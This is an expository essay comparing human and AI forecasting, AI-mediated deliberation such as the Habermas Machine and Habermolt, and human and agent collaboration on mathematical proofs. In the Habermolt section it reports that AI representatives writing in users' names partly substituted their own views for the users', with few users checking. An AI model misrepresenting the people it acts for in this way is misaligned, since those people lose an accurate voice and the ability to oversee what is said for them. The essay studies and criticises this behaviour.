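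Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments support its point about teams. A reader of an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute complained of the opposite bias, since the test compares a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd. Both objections are reasonable, because the superforecasters had the benefit of averaging but not of working together.

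The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest, with updates and with questions from people who have decisions to make. Its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and that leading AI companies have not accepted the company's invitation to compete. Good Judgment uses AI itself, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them.

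Another problem is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and a program can do quite well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus calculated that copying the market price would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50. In August 2026, the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi AI's best entry had 76.6. The institute's own simple models, which lack the search tools that competing systems use, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate after Dominus allowed for the lucky results expected from so many tests.

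The superforecasters and Cassi AI came closest. Other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis, so testing them separately is fair, and both beat the market. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100. Market prices therefore don't seem to have reached the minimum error that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, though superforecasters may be nearer to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts a clearer answer within a year or two, when AI systems will either have leveled off around the best human accuracy or gone far beyond it.

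A program that starts from a market price is partly summarizing what people think, so it isn't really forecasting alone. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to the system's explanation for one of these decisions, it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices. This works for interest rates because thousands of traders follow them. There may be no such price for the effect of a new vaccine policy in one country, and a program good at adjusting prices might do much worse there. A panel of people would also lose a useful starting point.

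### What cheap forecasts change

Agents forecast much more cheaply than people. Alexander asked a program from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it estimated 7% and listed 212 sources. Preseen's program estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. All three forecasts could be wrong for the same reason, but an expert at least found the FutureSearch program's answer reasonable.

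Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. At $20,000, one answer from the team costs as much as 2,500 from the program. De Neufville estimates needing a week for research and analysis that AI can do in half an hour. One company founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander thinks speed may explain such profits better than superior judgment, because a program can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets every week.

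With time and money equal, the near tie on Metaculus is a loss for the professionals, because the bots could have answered many more questions. A larger budget probably wouldn't have made the bots much more accurate on any one question, since adding bots to the team stopped helping so quickly. An official planning limits on farm antibiotics could ask the bots about 20 possible rules in each of 50 countries for $8,000, and ask again when circumstances change. A human panel could cover only a few of those 1,000 cases.

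Supporters of Tool AI might not have to give this up. FutureSearch's program is an agent in the strict sense, because it chooses its own searches for several minutes without anyone approving them. But it only reads and calculates, and people decide how to use its forecast. Karnofsky's exception for approved searches and Aguirre's wide category of Tool AI might both cover it. If the rules permitted such programs, a human group would have the same forecasts as everyone else and would fall behind mainly by overruling them badly. If the rules banned them, people could still produce forecasts of about the same accuracy, as of 2026, but only for the few questions that justified the expense.

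AI forecasts are less useful for events that are distant or have never happened before. Alexander asked both programs for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who belongs to a movement working for such a treaty, kept hoping for one on the grounds that the question was unlike those the programs had been shown to forecast well. This may be partly wishful thinking, as Alexander seems to suspect, but results from Metaculus and ForecastBench can't show that the programs are right about the treaty.

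De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to people making a decision, who also need to know why something is likely and what would change the odds. An agent can explore how the odds would change under dozens of alternatives in an afternoon. Treaty negotiators might use its answers to decide which obstacles to work on first, although nobody could score most of these conditional forecasts.

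## Structured deliberation, with human and AI mediators

Officials can use a forecast to judge what a limit on farm antibiotics would probably do, but they still have to decide whether the benefit justifies the cost to farmers. A vote or an average takes people's opinions on that question as they are. In deliberation, people exchange reasons and reconsider their opinions, and they often try to find a choice or a text they can all accept.

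Researchers can measure several results of a discussion. Agreement is how close people's views end up, or how many people endorse a statement. Discussion quality is how well people justify their proposals and answer objections. Accuracy is whether the group gets the right answer, where there is one. A group can have one without the others. For example, members who haven't shared what they know can immediately agree on the worse of two plans.

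### Deliberative polling

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it. Organizers survey a random sample of the population and give participants a briefing with the best arguments for and against each proposal, which experts with opposing views have checked for balance. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups with a trained moderator, question a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the same survey again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part.

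Discussion can also make people more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that this happens when people mostly hear arguments for their own side and want to fit in. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, explain how the method tries to counter both causes. The briefings and random groups supply the missing arguments, and participants give their final opinions in a confidential survey, so they have less reason to go along with the group. The discussion itself also seems necessary, because in earlier experiments that separated the parts of the method, people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all.

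Fishkin and colleagues tested the method on a large scale with America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 other people hardly changed their answers. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). On 26 of these, many Democrats and Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale. The table shows the gap between the two parties' average ratings on five of those 26 proposals.

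| Proposal | Gap before | Gap after | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.75 | 2.33 | Yes |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.10 | 3.14 | Yes |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 5.21 | 4.52 | Yes |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 4.59 | 4.98 | No |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.07 | 3.26 | No |

Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. The gap between the parties narrowed significantly on all five of the polarized immigration proposals but on only three of the six about climate and energy, so deliberation may do less to settle disputes over climate policy than the headline results suggest. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants eventually went back to their old views, though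 they remained more active in civic life.

Moderators are expensive, so the organizers replaced them with software for a second event in 2021, this time on climate and energy. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes how 962 people met by video in 104 groups. The software managed a queue of speakers, gave each one 45 seconds at a time, prompted people who were silent and intervened when somebody was uncivil. It polled participants on some judgments, such as whether they had covered a proposal well enough to move on. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people at other events had rated human moderators. This comparison is rough because groups were not randomly assigned to software or human moderators.

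Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. Most Republicans came to support serious action to reduce greenhouse gases, and Democrats became more favorable to new nuclear power plants. Perhaps the balanced evidence really does favor more action, or perhaps the briefing leaned that way despite the organizers' efforts. We can't tell which from the surveys, because they measured opinions and not whether the opinions were right. The 2019 event did test factual knowledge, which improved, but people can know more facts and still choose a bad policy.

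### Mapping opinion with Polis

Participants in a deliberative poll respond to proposals written by others. On Polis, an online platform, users write short statements and vote on one another's. The software turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, such as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, and puts people with similar rows in the same cluster. It then shows which statements divide the clusters and which have support in all of them.

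Suppose 600 doctors and 400 farmers vote on antibiotics. All the doctors and none of the farmers support a ban on routine use in farming, while 60% of each group support a subsidy for faster diagnostic tests. Both proposals have 60% support overall, so an ordinary poll would show no difference between them. Polis would show that the subsidy has support on both sides, without knowing anyone's profession. Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to consult the public on how to regulate Uber, where taxi drivers and passengers had very different interests.

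Polis scales well because voting on a short statement takes seconds. But *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems make little use of the meaning of what people write and may miss the reasons behind their votes. The software can find a compromise only if a participant has already written it.

### How the Habermas Machine works

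An AI mediator is a language model that drafts statements meant to win a group's agreement. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-studied one, the Habermas Machine, and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who emphasized communication as the way to reach mutual understanding. The Habermas Machine is a tool because it drafts text on request and people decide whether to accept it.

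The process starts with a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. One language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the drafts.

The software then uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election by the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. Suppose that two of five people like statement X best, one likes Y best, one Z and one W. Everyone whose favorite isn't Y ranks Y second. Three people prefer Y to X, and four prefer Y to Z or to W. Y wins because it beats every other statement in a direct contest, even though X has the most first choices. If no statement beats all the others, the method uses the size of the majorities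 to find a winner.

The members see the leading drafts, rank them for themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce new drafts, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the winners of the two rounds. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the election, which predicted and combined people's rankings, did most to produce statements that people endorsed. The model that made the predictions was small and dated, but it did better than a large general-purpose model of the time because the researchers had trained it on people's real rankings. This is modest evidence that people on a strict tool-only path could have good mediation without general assistants, although newer assistants may now predict rankings as well.

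### Its results and its critics

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on an AI mediator with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of people acting as mediators, and rated the AI's as clearer, more informative and less biased. They also tended to move towards a shared position. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly that was demographically representative of the UK.

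The AI's advantage over the human mediators was fairly small: participants preferred its statement in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Experienced negotiators might have done better than the people who played mediator, but they would have been much slower than the AI, which writes a statement in seconds. The same summary reports that disagreement fell in groups with AI mediation but not in groups that discussed the question without a mediator.

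Because the system tries to win the most endorsement, the researchers checked whether it favored the majority and ignored everyone else. They compared the meaning of the group statements with that of the members' opinions. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, and the statements revised after the critiques gave minority views more than their share. This extra weight could be helpful if the minority has noticed a real problem, such as a side effect of a vaccine, but less helpful if the minority is an industry protecting its profits. The system did not evaluate whether anyone's opinion was well founded, and the experiments measured agreement and people's impressions of the statements, but not accuracy.

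Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg criticized the study in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suggested that people may trust the system because they misunderstand how its design choices affect the result. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, quotes their warning that changing the model's parameters "would shift which statements are selected as most representative". The voting rule also affects the result. In the example with five people, X would win if the software counted only first choices, and a rule that considered only the most dissatisfied member might choose yet another statement. The members' opinions are the same in each case, so whoever chooses the rule has some power over the outcome.

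This criticism doesn't show that the Habermas Machine is less fair than a human mediator, who also makes choices that participants can't see. An advantage of software is that outsiders can inspect the voting rule and test the effects of changing it, if the owner lets them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says AI-assisted deliberation still needs open-source public platforms to reduce dependence on private vendors.

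Other critics think the study left out much of what makes deliberation valuable. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* objects that the study did not measure respect, trust or empathy between participants. The participants wrote only to the machine and never spoke to one another. Pearce, a former labor organizer, worries that people who leave negotiation to software will lose the skill of doing it themselves.

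Several members of the original team accept some of these limits in their 2026 reassessment. Tessler and colleagues note that privacy can make people more candid, but that a lack of trust between the parties could undermine a policy's implementation. They suggest showing participants the machine's predictions of their rankings so that people can correct any errors. They also discuss using such a system for negotiations between countries, which they call more speculative.

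Strategic behavior would probably be a bigger problem in those negotiations than in the experiments. The system treats what people write as their sincere opinion. A government that wanted a weaker climate treaty could exaggerate its objections, and it might gain from this if critiques gave minority views extra weight, as they did in the UK. Tessler and colleagues recommend research on detecting insincere opinions and on rules that encourage honesty. They don't report any tests with real political stakes.

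### AI before and during a discussion

AI can also help people prepare to talk to one another directly. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 people in the United States to one of three activities before a discussion. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew or merely assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. They then formed 391 groups of three, and each group discussed one policy by text: work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

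The researchers scored each message on an index of discussion quality, based on how well people justified their claims, respected counterarguments and tried to build consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and about 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group. Answering written questions without AI had no detectable effect. The chatbot's benefit was larger in groups whose members disagreed at the start (0.38 standard deviations) and unclear in groups without opposing views.

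The same language model that acted as the chatbot also scored the messages, so it may have given higher scores to the kind of argument it encourages. The researchers found its scores reliable when they compared them with another Google model's scores and with human judgments of 108 messages, but a larger check by people would be more convincing.

The chatbot affected when people changed their opinions more than how much they changed them. About 30% of the people who used it changed their rating of the policy before the discussion, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. By the end, opinions had shifted by an average of 0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale in all three conditions. The chatbot apparently didn't push people further than an ordinary discussion would have, which is reassuring about manipulation. But the groups didn't have to make a decision, so the experiment can't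 show whether better discussion leads to better choices.

Groups did make decisions in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities. They had five minutes per round and each proposed a split before and after the discussion. The researchers donated a total of $7,200 according to the final proposals, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely. The larger experiment, with 675 people, compared discussions without AI to discussions with two kinds of AI facilitator. One summarized what people had said, and the other looked for signs of trouble, such as agreement without reasons, and asked questions.

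Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but agreement after discussion was already so high (a median of 91 out of 100 in the first round) that there was little room for improvement. The facilitators did change how groups divided the money. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals, which made those proposals seem more important. Parisi and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and nobody can say whether the new split was better or worse.

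Most participants preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt that it included everyone. Yet members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before, and people spoke slightly less, with 14 messages per round instead of 15. The facilitators altered some decisions but did not bring people closer together. A satisfaction survey alone would have missed the effect on the money.

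None of these trials of AI mediation graded a group's answer as right or wrong, which would have been difficult for questions about values. The evidence that discussion improves accuracy comes from other work, such as the Good Judgment Project's experiments with teams. Officials dealing with antibiotic resistance could use scored forecasts to predict a policy's effects and deliberation to decide who should bear its burdens. But disputes often mix facts and values, and a mediator that looks for wording everyone can endorse may hide a factual disagreement that somebody should investigate.

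### When people run out of attention

If 1,000 people each spoke for 45 seconds, a meeting would take twelve and a half hours. Organizers avoid this by splitting people into small groups, but then most participants never hear from one another. An AI mediator could read all 1,000 opinions at once, but people would struggle to check whether its statement reflected them faithfully. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing the 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The mediator would produce a statement for each table, then one for each of ten clusters of tables, and then one for the whole group. People could inspect the statements at every level. The experiments used groups of at most five, so it is not yet known whether a statement would still be useful after three rounds of compromise.

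Even with an ideal mediator, people have to read, think and write. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) argue that human attention is therefore the main limit on how much deliberation a society can have. On their public website, Habermolt, AI representatives did most of the reading, thinking and writing. The site had hosted 140 deliberations when the paper was written. At 15 minutes each, a person would need 35 hours to take part in all of them.

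A representative first interviews its user and saves a description of the user's views. It regularly looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges it knows enough. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the statements other representatives have proposed, and may add one of its own. The site uses the Schulze method to choose a winner and recalculates the result whenever something changes. Users can edit anything their representative has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

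The representatives' opinions were suspiciously alike, especially when they were written without consulting users. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, those opinions had an average similarity of 0.745 with others in the same deliberation, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after the representative had interviewed its user on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer descriptions of users didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and the users interviewed may have been unusual, but the pattern suggests that the language model was partly substituting its own view for the user's.

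Of 91 people whose representatives had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their representatives wrote, but many probably never looked at it. Corrections usually affected what the representative wrote in future, but not what it had already said in other deliberations.

The winning statements also tended to be vague. Two AI judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A language model prompted once to read all the opinions and be specific produced statements that scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that specific statements represent the participants less well, but their judges disagreed. One found the specific statements more representative than a plain AI summary 26% of the time, and the other 87%.

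Habermolt's representatives are agents, because they choose which debates to join and take positions without anyone approving each step. The site makes no binding decisions, so mistakes do little harm. If a government used the same method to set a limit for farm antibiotics, people could overrule their representatives but would seldom do so. Aguirre's first condition for safe AI is that people make the important decisions, and a right to overrule that fewer than one in ten users exercise meets that condition only weakly. Requiring people to approve each opinion before it counts would restore their control but take up the time that Habermolt's designers hoped to save.

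## Dividing a research problem among many people or many agents

A citizens' assembly can decide that a country should pay for new antibiotics, but discovering them takes research. In 2026, AI agents made some of their most striking research progress in mathematics. Mathematicians had already spent more than fifteen years experimenting with large online collaborations, so mathematics allows an unusually direct comparison between many people and many agents.

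### Splitting, searching, joining and checking

A group dividing a research problem has to split it into parts, search for answers to them at the same time, combine the answers and check the result.

Searching benefits most from extra workers. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if each attempt has a 0.1% chance, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. As with pooled forecasts, extra attempts help less when they share mistakes.

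The group also has to recognize which attempts succeeded. Suppose 10,000 attempts at a proof produce ten correct ones and 500 that look convincing but contain an error. An expert who needs a week to judge each proof would take almost ten years to check all 510. A program that checked one a minute would finish in under nine hours.

Combining the parts also depends on checking them, because errors accumulate. If a proof has 50 steps and each has a 98% chance of being right, the whole proof has a 36% chance of being right (0.98⁵⁰). If reviewers catch nine out of ten errors and the workers correct them, that chance rises to about 90%. A group that checks slowly or unreliably therefore gains little from adding workers, whether they are people or agents.

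### Polymath

In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem in public, with each person contributing small ideas instead of finished work. For the first Polymath project, he chose a theorem about a many-dimensional version of tic-tac-toe. According to the theorem, if the board has enough dimensions, any set of squares that covers a fixed share of the board, however small, contains a complete line. A proof already existed, but Gowers wanted a more elementary one.

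The physicist Michael Nielsen, who wrote about the project with Gowers, counted about 800 substantive comments from 27 people over the next 37 days. By then Gowers thought the group had probably succeeded, and it later published its proof under the name D.H.J. Polymath.

The eighth project started from one person's breakthrough. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 70 million of each other. The Polymath group refined his method and reduced this distance to 4,680. James Maynard, working separately, then found a new method that reduced it to 600, and the group used his method to reach 246. Other Polymath projects stalled. One failed to solve a problem posed by Paul Erdős, but the mathematician Terence Tao used part of its work to solve it in 2015.

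Participants had to read the discussion to know what others had tried, and they checked one another's arguments by reading them. This worked for 27 people but would have been very hard with 2,000.

### The Equational Theories Project

In September 2024, Tao launched a project that removed much of this reading. The project, described in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), studied the laws that an operation such as addition can obey. For each pair of laws, participants wanted to know whether every operation that obeys the first must also obey the second.

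Averaging two numbers, for example, obeys the commutative law, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. But it breaks the associative law, which requires that the grouping doesn't matter either. Averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1, so the commutative law does not imply the associative law. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws, those that use the operation at most four times, which gave it 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications to prove or disprove.

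The questions were easy to split up because people could work on each one separately, and the answers were easy to combine. If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C, so roughly ten thousand proofs were enough to establish more than eight million true implications. Participants wrote their theorems and proofs as code in a programming language called Lean, and a small program checked that each step followed from the rules. So dozens of people, including amateurs, could contribute without anyone having to trust them or read everything they wrote.

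Software did most of the searching as well. The table for an operation on three elements has nine entries with three choices each, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible tables, few enough for a computer to try them all. Four elements allow about 4.3 billion, so trying every table soon becomes impractical. Automated theorem provers, which search for chains of logical steps, settled many of the remaining questions. People worked on the ones the software couldn't settle. Some of these had only infinite counterexamples, which participants learned to build one entry at a time without violating the law that had to hold. Chatbots contributed little beyond help with writing code.

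The software settled nearly all of the 22 million yes-or-no questions within weeks, and people spent months on the rest. By April 2025, less than seven months after the launch, Lean had confirmed every answer. This is the clearest success so far for a human collective with narrow tools, and even the strictest tool-only path would permit it. But few research problems consist of separate yes-or-no questions in such large numbers.

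Agents have since done comparable work on a problem that is much harder to split. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in August 2026. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had to translate a long and difficult argument into code. They wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's work and then proved the statements. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. Kevin Buzzard and Richard Taylor's project to do the same with human contributors was still under way in 2025. Both efforts relied on Lean's shared library of mathematics, which volunteers had spent years writing.

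### Short shifts and small teams

Ought, a nonprofit research group, studied how finely people can divide a problem. In its approach, called factored cognition, many people solve a hard problem together while each works briefly on one small part and never sees the whole. If this worked, people might be able to check an AI's reasoning piece by piece, and so supervise an AI too capable for any one of them to follow.

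In one of Ought's experiments, programmers worked on a puzzle in relay, each with ten minutes before passing their code and notes to somebody new. In another, participants judged arguments about a film review one step at a time without reading the whole review. These small experiments didn't establish that such a group can match one person who works on the problem long enough to understand it. Ought later turned to language models and built Elicit, a tool for searching research papers.

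Short shifts waste time because every new worker has to catch up. If each worker spends four minutes of a ten-minute shift reading notes, the group loses 40% of its labor. Shorter notes would save time but may leave out something the next person needs. An agent can read the same notes in seconds, so a problem can pass through many more agents before handovers take up too much of the working time.

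Larger teams also seem to do a different kind of research. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They wanted to know whether later work cited a paper in place of the research it was based on, or together with it. Let a be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. Their measure of disruption is

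D = (a − b)/(a + b + c).

If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 60 cite only its references, D is 0.2. D is 1 if every later paper cites the new paper without its references, and −1 if every one cites both. Papers by teams of 50 ranked about 70 percentile points lower on D than papers by single authors. Larger teams were more likely to develop existing directions and less likely to open new ones. The pattern persisted when Wu and colleagues compared the same people's work in teams of different sizes.

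Team size may not be the cause, because people choose large teams for projects that need them, such as building a particle detector. Citations are also an imperfect sign of originality. But the work on prime numbers fits the pattern, since Zhang and Maynard supplied the new methods and the Polymath group improved their results. It is unclear whether thousands of copies of one AI model count as a large team, because each can explore a different direction but all have had the same training.

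### Ten thousand agents and two mathematicians

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Under the prize rules, a proof of blowup counts with or without a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. The result without a force is stronger, because a force of zero also counts as smooth.

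OpenAI published a proof of Navier–Stokes blowup with a force on September 8, 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous agents directed by the company's mathematicians found the proof, and that Lean confirmed it. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumors on September 1 that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it set its agents to work on all the open ones. They solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model needed 17 more hours to write and verify the Lean version.

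The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving this problem, or about 270 each if all of them worked on it. Since 10,000 agents make almost 50 million pairs, most pairs can't have exchanged messages one to one. Willison estimates that the agents' output on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Navier–Stokes accounted for 43% of that output, or about $6.5 million, although the internal model's real cost may be quite different.

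People chose the problem, built the system and directed it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who spoke with OpenAI before the announcement, says the company first described very little human input, but it then emerged that a whole team had tried several approaches and had started the model on easier problems. If so, people did some of the work of dividing up the problem, and the agents did most of the searching and combining of results.

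Buckmaster had spent most of a year in a private collaboration on related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. They began with Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method of repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples to a flow and letting the larger movements amplify them. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex throughout, and made slow progress until a breakthrough in August. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, they released proofs of blowup with a smooth force for several other fluid equations. Tao (2026) noted that the arguments contained significant AI input, which the two had spent weeks reworking into an acceptable form.

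On November 20 they released a proof of Navier–Stokes blowup without a force. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a computer first calculates an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then converts this into an exact solution. Tao describes this approach as one of the routes mathematicians expected to work, and says the paper still needs a professional write-up. The two also worked with Matei Coiculescu to prove blowup without a force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Lean has verified both proofs.

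Two people working with AI proved a stronger theorem than 10,000 agents had proved a little over ten weeks earlier. This is good evidence that expert guidance was still valuable in late 2026, but weak evidence for a tool-only path, because Codex and Claude can carry out long tasks without approval of each step. The two efforts also differed in time, models and computing power, so they don't show which way of working is more efficient.

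### Who deserves the credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their unpublished drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. Buckmaster says OpenAI agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after hearing about their work. He was also suspicious of OpenAI's use of a smooth force, since hardly anyone else he knew was trying that approach. He doesn't claim to know whether OpenAI used their data.

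OpenAI acknowledges that the rumor turned out to concern Buckmaster and Alpöge, but says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. In the statement Willison quotes, it says the proofs differ significantly. It also says it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Live Science, OpenAI also said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that no evidence proves the model trained on the pair's private work.

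Even on OpenAI's account, the 88 hours leave out a human contribution, the rumor that gave OpenAI a reason to try these problems that week. Willison suggests that just knowing a solution exists may persuade a company to spend millions of dollars looking for it.

Alpöge's and Claude's contributions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859, are even harder to separate. Alpöge released the proof, which also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, on November 20. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026), he said he had discovered it "working with Claude" and had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, doubted that any human had been about to find it. Another mathematician, Nestor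 Guillen, thought the back-and-forth Alpöge described showed AI working "more like a tool".

The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. A person can't have approved each step of an argument that long, so Claude was acting as an agent for most of the work, even if Alpöge's suggestions were essential.

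An earlier result had a simpler division of labor. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain solutions of an equation, called zeros, all lie on one line. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. People supplied the request and the earlier research, and two mathematicians then validated the paper. Anthropic wrote in August that it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a full proof.

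### How often agents succeed

Judging how well agents do research requires counting their failures as well as their famous successes. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of those attempted. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. A company running agents can therefore tolerate a 94% failure rate that would be unsustainable for a mathematician who spent a year on each problem.

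Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

Human collectives were much slower. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, some of them because people had rediscovered old solutions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published by the LessWrong user djbinder in December 2026, tracks progress on the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with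 a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the agents weren't just disproving false statements.

How often papers mention something is only a rough guide to its importance. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that AI has probably sped up mathematics, but that the value of its contributions is hard to quantify. Knowledge may not have grown as fast as the number of new papers, which doubled in less than a year in some areas.

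First Proof, a nonprofit run by mathematicians, tests AI under more controlled conditions. It collects problems that people have solved but not yet published, so a model can't find the answers online. According to its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each system in the October test had 24 hours, no human help, and one attempt at each of ten problems with proofs of at most 12 pages. About 30 referees judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. The table compares two systems' October results with their June results (First Proof, 2026).

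| System | Correct in June | Cost in June | Correct in October | Cost in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 | $3,200 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $36 |

ProofCouncil, built by an academic team, uses models from several companies. In October, it answered two more of the ten problems correctly than OpenAI's model alone and cost about $1,850 more. Each problem was solved by at least one system. The only system built on a model that anyone can download cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every answer it submitted.

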